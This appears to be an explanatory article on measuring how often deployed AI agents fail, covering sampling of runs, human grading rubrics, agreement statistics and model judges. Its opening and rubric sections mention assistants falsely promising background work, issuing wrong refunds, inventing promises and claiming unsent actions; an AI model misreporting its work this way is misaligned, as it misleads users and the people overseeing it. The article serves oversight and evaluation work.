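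A user's mood can reveal a problem even without a complaint. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for worsening sentiment and work out whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, the assistant kept promising to deliver work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake only became apparent when the user reported the lost data.

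Reviewing runs more often when they are twice as likely to fail helps find failures but does little to improve the estimate of how common they are. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of the support agent's runs, and these runs fail about 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the rest. Reviewing 100 of them would find about five failures instead of three. But 82% of all failures are in the other runs, and even the best division of 600 reviews between the two groups would only reduce the overall margin from ±1.33 to ±1.32 percentage points.

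Other signals also have flaws. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, note that an unusually slow run or one with many tool calls may be good, and that a model trained to flag failures is biased towards the kinds it was trained on. They suggest starting with more exploratory methods, such as grouping similar traces and reading a few from each group, then relying more on specific signals as the team learns what goes wrong.

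A good model judge is a much stronger signal than any of these. The support company's judge would flag 3,636 of the week's runs, made up of 1,207 of the 1,420 failures and 2,429 good runs. About 33% of flagged runs are failures, compared with 0.46% of unflagged ones. If the company stratifies by this flag, Neyman allocation assigns 212 reviews to flagged runs and 388 to unflagged ones, and the overall margin falls to ±0.78 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,760 reviews to match that. The estimate still comes from the human grades, and the judge only influences which runs people read.

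Pinterest's system uses a continuous risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

$$\text{views} \times (\text{score}^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a year of daily use, sampling with $\gamma = 1$ raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. (A language model labelled the items, with human checks.) A simulation with 10,000 labels showed how far this can go. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and $\gamma = 2$ narrowed it by another 15% or so. At $\gamma = 4$, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because a few items with tiny chances of selection, and therefore enormous weights, dominated the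 estimate.

### Why some reviews must stay random

Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of being selected. Suppose the support company has people review only the runs its judge flags. Its estimate would settle at 1,207 failures out of 50,000 runs, or 2.41%, and reviewing more flagged runs would never reveal the other 213 failures. The company also wouldn't notice if the judge started missing more failures, because reviewers would never see them.

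Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how a similar gap can arise by accident. To remove bad videos quickly, a team may review those with the highest classifier scores first, so the unreviewed videos are mostly low-scoring. The suggested remedy is to group videos by score and weight each group by its true share. This removes the bias if, among videos with similar scores, the chance of going unreviewed doesn't depend on whether the video is bad. It can't help with a group that has no reviewed videos.

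A very small chance of selection is almost as bad as none. If the company gave unflagged runs only 50 of its 600 reviews, each of those reviews would represent 927 runs. In about four weeks out of five, reviewers would find no failures in the unflagged runs, and the estimate would be close to 2.41% with an interval that is too narrow. A single failure would raise the estimate to about 4.3%. By the rule of three, 50 reviews without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 6% for the unflagged runs. Even with 388 unflagged reviews, there is a 17% chance of finding no failures, so the company shouldn't expect every week's calculated interval to be as reliable as the ±0.78 suggests.

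The safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for runs picked at random from all traffic. If $\rho$ is the random share and $q_i$ is the chance that a run would have if the company spent all its reviews on targeted sampling, the combined chance is

$$\pi_i = \rho\,\frac{n}{N} + (1-\rho)\,q_i .$$

When 30% of reviews are chosen at random, every run has at least a 0.36% chance of selection, so no reviewed run represents more than 278 runs, compared with 83 in a simple random sample. In general, a random share of $\rho$ limits the largest weight to $1/\rho$ times the weight in a simple random sample. Pinterest's $\epsilon$ also keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and Pinterest gives items without a risk score a typical one so that new content can still be sampled.

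All of this assumes that the company randomly selects the runs people read. Complaints that a manager picks by hand still have to stay out of the estimate, but the company can make runs with complaints a separate stratum and sample from it at random. It should assign strata when it draws the sample, so that a later complaint doesn't move a run to another stratum.

### Reviewing the runs where the judge is unsure

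A human grade adds little when a judge is confident and right that a run failed. *Active sampling* therefore sends human reviewers the runs where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) introduced a version for estimating rates and compared it with random sampling. Choosing runs by the judge's uncertainty is separate from combining the judge's scores with human grades, though the estimators in this line of work do both.

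Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the optimal rule: a run's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on runs like it,

$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid x\big]},$$

where $Y$ is the human grade and $f(x)$ the judge's score for run $x$. The logic is the same as in Neyman allocation, with the judge's error in place of the spread of the grades. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* applies it to whole strata and finds that separate review rates save most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and badly in others.

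Nobody knows the judge's true error on an ungraded run, so teams use the judge's own confidence instead. Suppose the judge reports a 50% chance of failure for one run and 1% for another. If both figures are accurate, the typical errors are 0.5 and 0.1, and the first run should be five times as likely to be reviewed. If the judge is overconfident and reports 0.01% for the second run, the ratio becomes fifty to one. Relative to uncertain runs, a failure among runs like the second is then ten times less likely to be sampled than it would be with the accurate figure, and if sampled, it counts for ten times as much in the estimated failure rate.

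Li and colleagues tested this on three text-labelling tasks, using GPT-4o's stated confidence, and found that ordinary active sampling often produced wide intervals. On election survey data with a poorly trained predictor, it did worse than random sampling. They instead mix active and random sampling, as in the formula for the random share, but choose the mixture from data. They use an initial batch of labels to measure the predictor's errors, and move towards random sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. In their experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone. Merad and colleagues point out that the weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the uncertainty scores are poor, though poor scores reduce its precision.

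### How much clever sampling gains over simple sampling

Studies of active sampling often compare it only with plain random sampling. A harder test is to compare it with a simple stratified sample that uses the same judge scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, ran that test on four collections in which people had already graded every item. Three contained human preferences between AI answers, with 648 to 2,870 items each. For the fourth, people had checked 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems against the cited evidence. The researchers hid the human grades, revealed about a quarter of them using each sampling method, and measured how far the resulting estimate was from the true average. They repeated the draw many times.

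The baseline uses the judge scores only to sort the items into ten bins. It then draws from each bin in proportion to its size and takes the stratified mean of the human grades. Without the bins, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. With the bins, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

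Unequal review quotas reduced the error for some systems and increased it for others. Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated probabilities to predict where human grades would vary most, then assigned more reviews there using Neyman's rule. The error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, and the changes ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher.

In the best case, all the human grades within each of the five lowest-scoring bins were identical, so moving reviews elsewhere lost nothing. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in the top bin almost certain to be good, so the rule cut that bin's quota from 25 reviews to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers, and their grades varied too much for five reviews to measure the bin well. Exaggerating the judge's confidence increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while toning it down reduced the error in 20.

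A team could instead spend part of its budget on a pilot to learn where grades vary. Quotas learned from a pilot did worse than quotas based on judge scores for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two kinds of quota did better than using the score-based ones for 17 of those systems, but in only one of the eight preference configurations. Nominal 95% intervals also became unreliable, covering the truth only 88% to 94% of the time. One reason is that the pilot grades helped decide how many more reviews their bin received, and so affected their own weight in the final average. A company that samples every week can avoid this problem by setting this week's quotas from last week's grades and estimating this week's rate from this week's grades alone.

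Active sampling did no better against the stratified baseline. Li and colleagues' method beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the ten-bin stratified sample for only four. It also went over its review budget in about 48% of the trials, because it fixes only the expected number of reviews.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score bins and proportional sampling, with fewer bins when the budget is small. In one of their datasets, spreading 100 reviews over 40 strata left 30 of them with only two reviews each, and halving the number of bins lowered the error.

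The advice needs some adjustment for an agent that rarely fails. None of these collections consists of agent runs, and a quarter of all items is far more than the 1.2% the support company reviews. Unequal quotas help more when failures are rare and the judge finds most of them. With flagged and unflagged runs as strata, proportional sampling would give the company a margin of ±1.14, compared with ±0.78 for reviewing 212 flagged and 388 unflagged runs. Even if the judge detected only 60% of failures, rather than the 85% the company believed, the unequal split would give ±1.09 and proportional sampling ±1.24. The split still helps in that case because unflagged runs receive nearly two-thirds of the reviews, whereas the quotas that failed in Liu and colleagues' worst case had cut a bin's reviews by four-fifths based on the judge's confidence.

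## Grading agent runs by hand

However the company draws its sample, the estimate depends on what the reviewers decide about each run.

### One review from start to finish

To grade the kettle refund, the reviewer needs the customer's request, the refund policy in force that day, the agent's tool calls with their results, and the records before and after the run. The quickest way to show the records is a list of changes, which here contains only a new refund of $64 and a new message to the customer, with no photo or return label. hamel.dev recommends placing such results next to the trace and collapsing long tool outputs until the reviewer wants them. For *OSReward* (2026), a collection of graded runs by computer-using agents, annotators had to go through every screenshot, thought and action before judging, not just the final screen.

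The reviewer first decides whether the outcome met the request. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) judge this by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume this user would forgive an agent for booking the right table through a different website, or for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unrequested warranty. Next the reviewer checks whether the agent broke a rule, and then whether it did anything nobody had asked for. These side effects need a separate check because no rubric can list in advance everything an agent might do by mistake. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts graded more than 1,300 runs by web agents and also labeled side effects separately.

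A short rubric for the support agent could look like this:

| Criterion | The run fails if | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the customer did not get what the request and the policy called for | Fail: $64 for a $38 kettle |
| Required checks | the agent skipped a mandatory check, such as a photo of damaged goods or proof of identity before closing an account | Fail: no photo |
| Side effects | the agent changed a record that neither the request nor the policy called for | Pass |
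| True statements | the agent told the customer something that the records contradict | Fail: no label sent |

A run passes only if it meets every criterion. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Apple's test environment for agents that work with images and tools, applies the same rule with five criteria. Its model judge bases its grades on tool results and the database, never on the agent's own account. Among runs that left the database close to the expected state, 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's still failed, mostly because the agent had ignored an instruction, got a fact wrong or caused a side effect. Comparing final records alone would have missed many of these failures.

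The reviewer then records the overall grade, the grade for each criterion, the rubric version and a one-sentence reason that points to the evidence, such as "refunded the toaster's price at step 4". If a record is missing, the reviewer should enter "cannot grade", and someone with more access should finish the review.

Some failures aren't the agent's fault. If the payments system is down, the customer gets no money even if the agent does everything right. Rosset and colleagues therefore grade the outcome separately from the *process*, or how well the agent acted in the circumstances. *OSReward* discards runs ruined by network faults, which makes sense when the aim is to compare judges on the agent's own mistakes. In live work, that policy would discard runs that let customers down. The company can instead count them as failures and tag the cause.

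### What kind of grade to give

To calculate a failure rate, the company needs a yes or no for every run. With a scale from 1 to 5, it would still have to choose a pass mark, and the rate would depend on that choice. According to hamel.dev, reviewers also disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 30 answers from an agent that interprets factory simulations. On a scale of 0 to 100, their scores differed by 10.67 points on average, so an answer near any pass mark could easily pass with one expert and fail with the other.

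The evidence that people agree more on yes/no questions is weaker than the raw agreement rates suggest. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who independently assessed the same review comments agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 59.9% of the time on its significance, rated on a three-level scale. But these are different questions, and three options leave more room to disagree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is explained further on, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. The better argument for pass/fail grading is that it matches the quantity the company wants to estimate. Severity still matters, because closing the wrong account is more serious than overpaying by $26, but graders can record it in a separate field.

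Grading every step takes far more work than grading the whole run. The 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain over 63,000 steps, or about 35 each. If the support company's runs were that long, its 600 reviews would become 21,000. Step grades also don't determine the grade for the run. *CUARewardBench* (2025) deliberately includes good steps from failed runs and bad steps from successful ones.

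People can judge single steps fairly consistently. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts who had passed a proficiency test labelled each step independently and agreed on 89.1% of them. Finding the step that made a run fail is much harder. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a software background reviewed 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones, looking for the decisive mistake. They named a step in 23 of the failed runs. Only 2 of those steps fell in the stretch where the agent's measured chance of success collapsed, and 10 came after the point of no return. The study tested only one person on this task, but model judges did no better.

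The cause of a failure also seems harder to label than the harm it does. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* (2026). They matched the final label 80–88% of the time for the harm and 60–72% of the time for how the agent failed. The company should therefore grade the whole run and treat the reviewer's note on the first visible mistake as a lead for the engineers to investigate.

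When to grade also matters, because some failures show up late. The agent may tell a customer that a spare part fits her kettle, and nobody learns that it doesn't until she returns it three weeks later. Grading immediately gives the company a failure rate while it can still act on it, but waiting brings the measured rate closer to the failure rate as defined, which assumes full evidence.

The company can do both by grading runs immediately and reviewing the same runs again after a fixed delay, such as 30 days. If 17 of 600 runs fail at first and 3 more fail on the second review, the estimated failure rate rises from 2.8% to 3.3%. The company should compare this week's first grades only with first grades from earlier weeks, or the latest week will look better than it was. If it can't review every run again, it should choose some at random rather than rely on complaints.

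### Criteria that change as people grade

Reviewers often change their standards while they grade. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked well-known names out of tweets. Two participants began by failing any answer with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer. One participant twice failed an answer just to be consistent with earlier grades.

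Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade but work out those criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would solve this problem, because the participants adapted their criteria to whatever the model produced. Their study can't test this, since each person had at most 40 minutes and started without an agreed rubric.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the possibility that people partly fit their criteria to the examples in front of them. This is a danger when measuring a failure rate, because a reviewer who has watched the agent skip the photo fifty times may start to think of skipping it as normal.

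If the grading criteria drift partway through a sample, the resulting failure rate is hard to interpret. Suppose the support company's reviewers decide after 300 runs that promising a refund date is a failure, and 2% of otherwise good runs contain such a promise. The first half of the sample would show a failure rate of about 2.8% and the second about 4.8%. The average, 3.8%, would not be the failure rate under either rule. Written criteria can also differ considerably between experienced teams. Rosset and colleagues regraded 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and failed 8 of them under their own guidelines.

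A pilot round removes much of the early drift. All reviewers grade the same 100 or so runs, which are left out of the estimate. A random hundred would contain only about three failures, so half of the pilot runs should be ones with complaints or judge flags. The advice on hamel.dev is to start with open notes and write the detailed rubric afterwards, because people with a checklist tend to overlook what isn't on it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports only moderate agreement in its first round of labels and attributes this to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the categories. A second person later trained on separate cases before labelling the real ones.

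The company records disputed cases from the pilot as written precedents, each with an example and a reason: "The agent refunded the delivery charge as well as the item. This is a fail unless the whole order was faulty." It then keeps the rubric fixed until reviewers finish the week's sample.

When the rubric changes, reviewers often need to reread only some of the old runs. A stricter rule can only turn passes into failures, so they reread just the runs that passed, which number 583 in a typical week. If the rule is looser, only the 17 failed runs need rereading, because the passes would still pass. To keep a trend comparable, the company can regrade a random sample of an earlier week's runs under the new rubric.

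### Blind grading and a second reviewer

Reviewers should not know anything about a run that could bias their grade before they read it. If the company samples flagged and unflagged runs separately, a reviewer who knows which group a run came from will expect to find problems or not. The company should mix the groups in one queue and hide why each run was selected. When it compares two versions of the agent, it should also hide which version produced each run. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) shuffled the explanations and hid which agent had written each one when two people graded the work of four agents.

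hamel.dev considers one trusted expert enough for most small and medium-sized companies. This avoids disputes, but nobody can then tell how far the failure rate depends on that person's reading of the rubric. Having a second person grade some of the runs independently makes that visible. If the support company spends 100 of its 600 reviews on second grades, it covers 500 different runs, and the margin of error grows only from ±1.33 to ±1.46 percentage points. The second reviewer should receive every run that the first one failed, mixed with randomly chosen passes. Any overall agreement figure then needs the same weighting as a stratified sample.

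Graders can settle disagreements in several ways. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four students graded each run and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Rosset and colleagues used a third grader to break ties. A discussion can reveal that someone overlooked a tool result, but the more senior person may win because of their seniority. A third grader who hasn't heard the arguments avoids that problem but doesn't explain why the first graders disagreed. hamel.dev recommends finding the part of the rubric that caused the disagreement, adding a rule for it, and having an expert decide any cases that remain. The company should keep the original grades whichever method it uses, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the rubric is clear.

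### Whether a model's verdict sways the reviewer

Seeing a model judge's verdict can change reviewers' grades, which is a risk of showing it to them first to save time. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, contract annotators graded 106 web agent runs unaided, with at least two people on each run, and then saw a model judge's verdict and scores. They changed 16.6% of their outcome grades, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures that the annotators had missed and the judge had found. That is plausible for long runs full of screenshots, but deference to the judge would produce the same pattern.

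*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how strongly people can defer to a model's suggestions. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a model. Without suggestions, the majority of five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them, including in the group that knew the suggestions came from an AI. The number of excerpts given one theme rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time.

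The effect also makes the model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It got 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers had no special training, so a refund specialist with the payment records open may be harder to sway. But a company that tests its judge against grades made with the judge's help still risks measuring the judge's influence on the graders.

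A safer procedure is to lock the reviewers' grades before showing them the model judge's verdicts, and to test the judge against the locked grades. If a reviewer then wants to change a grade, another person who doesn't know which grade came from the model can decide from the records.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two reviewers grade the same 200 runs:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
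|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 180 | 6 |
| First reviewer fails | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 188 runs, or 94%. But each of them passes 93% of runs, so they would agree often even if they graded at random in those proportions. Both would pass a run with probability 0.93 × 0.93 and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.07, which makes 87.0% in total. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually achieved:

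$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.940 - 0.870}{1 - 0.870} \approx 0.54,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa is low here because failures are rare. If each reviewer had failed half the runs and they had still disagreed on 12, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Kappa can therefore change even when the reviewers' skill doesn't. If two reviewers each catch 90% of true failures, wrongly fail 1% of good runs, and make mistakes independently, they would agree on 97.7% of the support agent's routine runs, with a kappa of 0.57. On account closings, where failures are ten times as common, they would agree on only 94.8% of runs, but kappa would be 0.83.

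Real studies contain more extreme cases. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who labelled agent traces agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". In *AVCORP* (2026), agreement was 99.5% and kappa was exactly 0. If both reviewers pass every run, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

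A common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives it as $2p_o - 1$, which is 0.88 for the 200 runs. PABAK only rescales the raw agreement, so it can hide a serious problem. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports 90.4% agreement between two raters, a PABAK of 0.808 and a kappa of −0.011, and attributes the low kappa to skewed labels. But each rater rejected 5% of the items, and with 90.4% agreement, they can both have rejected only the same 0.2% or so of items. Because the raters almost never rejected the same item, the near-zero kappa is more informative than the PABAK for anyone who wants to find faulty items.

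Reporting agreement on passes and on failures separately is more useful. In the example, when one reviewer passes a run, the other agrees 97% of the time, but when one fails a run, the other agrees 57% of the time (8 of 14). The company should also check how much the disputes affect the estimated failure rate, which in this sample is 4% if all 12 split runs are good and 10% if all 12 are failures. Kappa is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 in this case.

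*Krippendorff's alpha* approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, here 12 of 200, or 6%. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the grades among the runs. The 400 grades include 28 failures, so two grades drawn at random differ 13.05% of the time, and alpha is also 0.54. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of reviewers, allows for runs that some of them didn't grade, and on a rating scale can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. It is as sensitive to rare failures as kappa is.

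### How often people agree about agent runs

Several studies have measured how closely people agree when they grade the same agent runs. In most of them, the reviewers judged whether the run succeeded. But in *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 types of error occurred in failed runs, and in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts of agents working together.

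| Study | What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Success of the run | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| *AgentRewardBench* | Labels for whole runs | 89.3% | – |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Success of the run | 88.4% | – |
| Rosset and colleagues | Success of the run | – | 0.53–0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Quality of the process | – | 0.36–0.45 |
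| *AgentProcessBench* | Each step | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| *AlphaDiana* | Types of error | 86.8% | 0.47 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Invented values | – | 0.40 |

People who judge whether a run succeeded thus disagree on roughly one run in nine. They agree less often when they judge the quality of the process or try to spot every invented value. *Failure as a Process* reports higher kappas, from 0.78 to 0.94, but both of its reviewers worked from the same draft labels by Claude Opus 4.6. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions inflate measured agreement.

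The support company can't assume that its reviewers will also disagree on one run in nine. The mobile runs and Ma and colleagues' runs were close to an even mix of successes and failures, on tasks meant to be difficult. If the company's reviewers did disagree on 11% of runs, they would dispute 66 of the 600, nearly four times the number of true failures in a typical sample. Routine support requests are probably clearer than those tasks, but the company would have to double-grade its own runs to find out.

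Ma and colleagues' protocol is a good model for that exercise. They drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent setups, and three specialists in tool-using agents graded all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each specialist received the same information as the judge: its instructions, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of differences between the expected and actual database. The specialists traced each difference to its cause in the run, decided whether it violated the criteria, and checked whether the agent had met every request. By majority vote, they passed 44 of the 100 runs. The majority verdict on each run became the reference for testing the judge.

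When human reviewers and the model judge get the same material, any disagreement between them comes from judgment, not missing information. But if that material is incomplete, they can all agree and still be wrong. For example, if the support company's review packet omitted the record of sent emails, neither the reviewers nor the judge could tell that the return label was never sent. The company therefore needs human grades based on the judge's material to compare reviewers and judge fairly, and at least some based on the full records to estimate the failure rate.

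## Setting up a language model as judge and testing it for bias

The support company's reviewers can grade 600 runs a week, while a model judge can read all 50,000. To set one up, the company has to decide what to show the model, what to ask it and what form the answer should take.

### What the judge reads

The cheapest judge reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much such a judge can notice, using a simulated support desk with seven tools, a written procedure and a scripted agent that always followed it. Mohammadi added one fault at a time to correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded every run from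 the request and reply alone, and also from all the steps with an instruction to check each one.

| Runs | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged when checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a fault that left the reply unchanged | 55% | 100% |
| 50 that stopped too early | 100% | 96% |
| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% |
| 100 clean | 33% | 0% |

The 55% in the first row reflects the judge's tendency to flag refund runs, where most of these faults were, rather than any detection of the faults. For each of these runs, the judge read the same text as for the undamaged original, and it flagged the originals just as often.

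A judge that sees every step can still miss errors if it isn't told to check each one. In a follow-up, Mohammadi gave the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was acceptable. The judge still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without the check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool. It had caught all 50 when told to check each step.

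Even a full trace can leave out what happened to the company's records. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* that their judge, which sees only the trace, can't tell whether a database changed if the trace doesn't show it. Ma and colleagues solve this problem with their list of database differences. A live run has no expected database to compare with, but the company can give the judge the same list of changed records that its human reviewers see.

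A judge can grade a long trace whole or in parts. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *iOSWorld*, a test environment with 26 iPhone apps. One judge read the whole run, while the other graded each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot showed it. On 128 runs that people had also graded, agreement with the human grades (kappa) was 0.77 for the whole-run judge and 0.61 for the screenshot judge. The screenshot judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge, partly because it gave full credit for partial progress.

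*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades every step of runs that can have hundreds of them, but its final design also sends the entire run in a single request. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) grades each step separately, using only the information the agent had at that moment. That suits a safeguard that must act before the next step, but there is no reason to withhold later events from a judge that grades finished runs.

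### Simple designs and elaborate ones

Elaborate judges have rarely done better than simple ones. *AgentRewardBench* (April 2025) compared twelve judges on web-agent runs that experts had graded. The simple design read the agent's steps and either the final screenshot or a text description of the final page, then answered the same questions as the experts. Another design first had a model summarise the changes on each page, which can leave out the detail that made a run fail. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model for both, experts agreed with 67.7% of the simple judge's passes and 52.5% of the other's.

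Giving the judge more material didn't always help either. Experts agreed with 62.1% of GPT-4o mini's passes when it saw both the final screenshot and the page description, and with 64.5% when it saw the screenshot alone. That gap is small, and the two setups scored almost the same on a combined measure that also counts missed successes.

Experts still rejected 30% of the runs passed by the best judge configuration, GPT-4o with the page description. This figure can't be applied to the support agent, which fails 2.84% of the time. The web agents failed most of their tasks, so the judge had many more failures it could pass by mistake.

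*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, on 931 runs by phone agents. It compared six judge designs, each with five models. The simplest design gave the judge the task, the agent's actions in order and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. With Gemini 3 Flash, it agreed with the human grade on 90.9% of runs, the best result in the study. It was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons with more elaborate designs, and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 21,900 for its closest competitor.

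Showing this judge only the last screenshot lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. It also did 3 to 4 points worse with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 somewhat larger ones or 12 larger still. Keeping the judge simple therefore means leaving out extra processing while still showing it enough of the run to follow what happened.

Among the four strongest designs, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, and the design explained only 11%. But a bigger model isn't always a better judge. Jang and colleagues had six models grade the same 128 runs. Gemini 3 Flash agreed best with people, with a kappa of 0.79, and GPT-5.4 Mini was second with 0.77. The full-size GPT-5.4 came last with 0.51 because it was too strict. It rejected 27 runs that people had passed and accepted only one that people had failed. A company should try several models on its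 own graded runs before choosing one.

### Criteria and notes on the right answer

The company can ask the judge about all the rubric's criteria in one request or send a separate request for each. Jang and colleagues list every criterion in a single prompt, while Chong and colleagues ask about one at a time. Neither study compared the two methods. The support company has four criteria, so separate requests would bring its weekly total to 200,000 requests instead of 50,000.

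With either layout, each added criterion raises the overall false alarm rate, because a run fails if it fails any criterion. If each of the four answers independently flagged 5% of good runs by mistake, the judge as a whole would flag 18.5% of them. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each answer could wrongly flag only about 1.3% of good runs.

Some criteria are also much harder for a judge than others. Jang and colleagues found no judge errors on 29 criteria about simple actions such as tapping a button, but a 15% error rate on whether the agent had reported the right answer. Similarly, in the table from Mohammadi's test, the step-checking judge caught every fault in the agent's actions but only 18% of the invented promises. The support company could reasonably compromise by sending the judge one request about the agent's actions and another about its statements to the customer.

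The judge also needs a description of a correct run. Chong and colleagues (March 2026), most of them at the software company SAP, write this description as a set of *grading notes*. Each note states one thing that must happen, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For every note, the judge, GPT-4.1, receives the task, the agent's steps and the conversation. It must give a short argument, then answer "complete" or "incomplete". They run the judge several times and take the majority verdict.

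They compared these verdicts with human ones for agents built on four different models, using two sets of tasks:

| Agent's model | Kappa, airline tasks | Kappa, phone-assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

These values are high, but each comes from only 27 to 42 notes across nine or ten runs. A kappa of 0.60 from 40 notes is uncertain by roughly 0.25 or more in either direction. Chong and colleagues also counted a verdict as correct whenever the human reviewer found the case ambiguous, which raises the figures. Agreement was lowest in both columns when GPT-4.1 judged an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1. That might be bias, but with so few runs it might equally be chance.

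Live requests have no reference answer to turn into notes, so the support company would write notes for each kind of request. For damaged goods, two notes could be "The customer's photo is on file before the refund" and "The refund equals the price of the damaged item". A program can fill in the price from the order, so that the judge reads "The refund is $38" and doesn't have to work out which item the customer meant.

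### The form of the answer

Chong and colleagues and Mohammadi both ask the judge for its reasoning before its verdict. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each based on what it has already written, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it and may simply justify it. The order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they answer. Jang and colleagues ask for the verdict first, and their judge still reached a kappa of 0.77.

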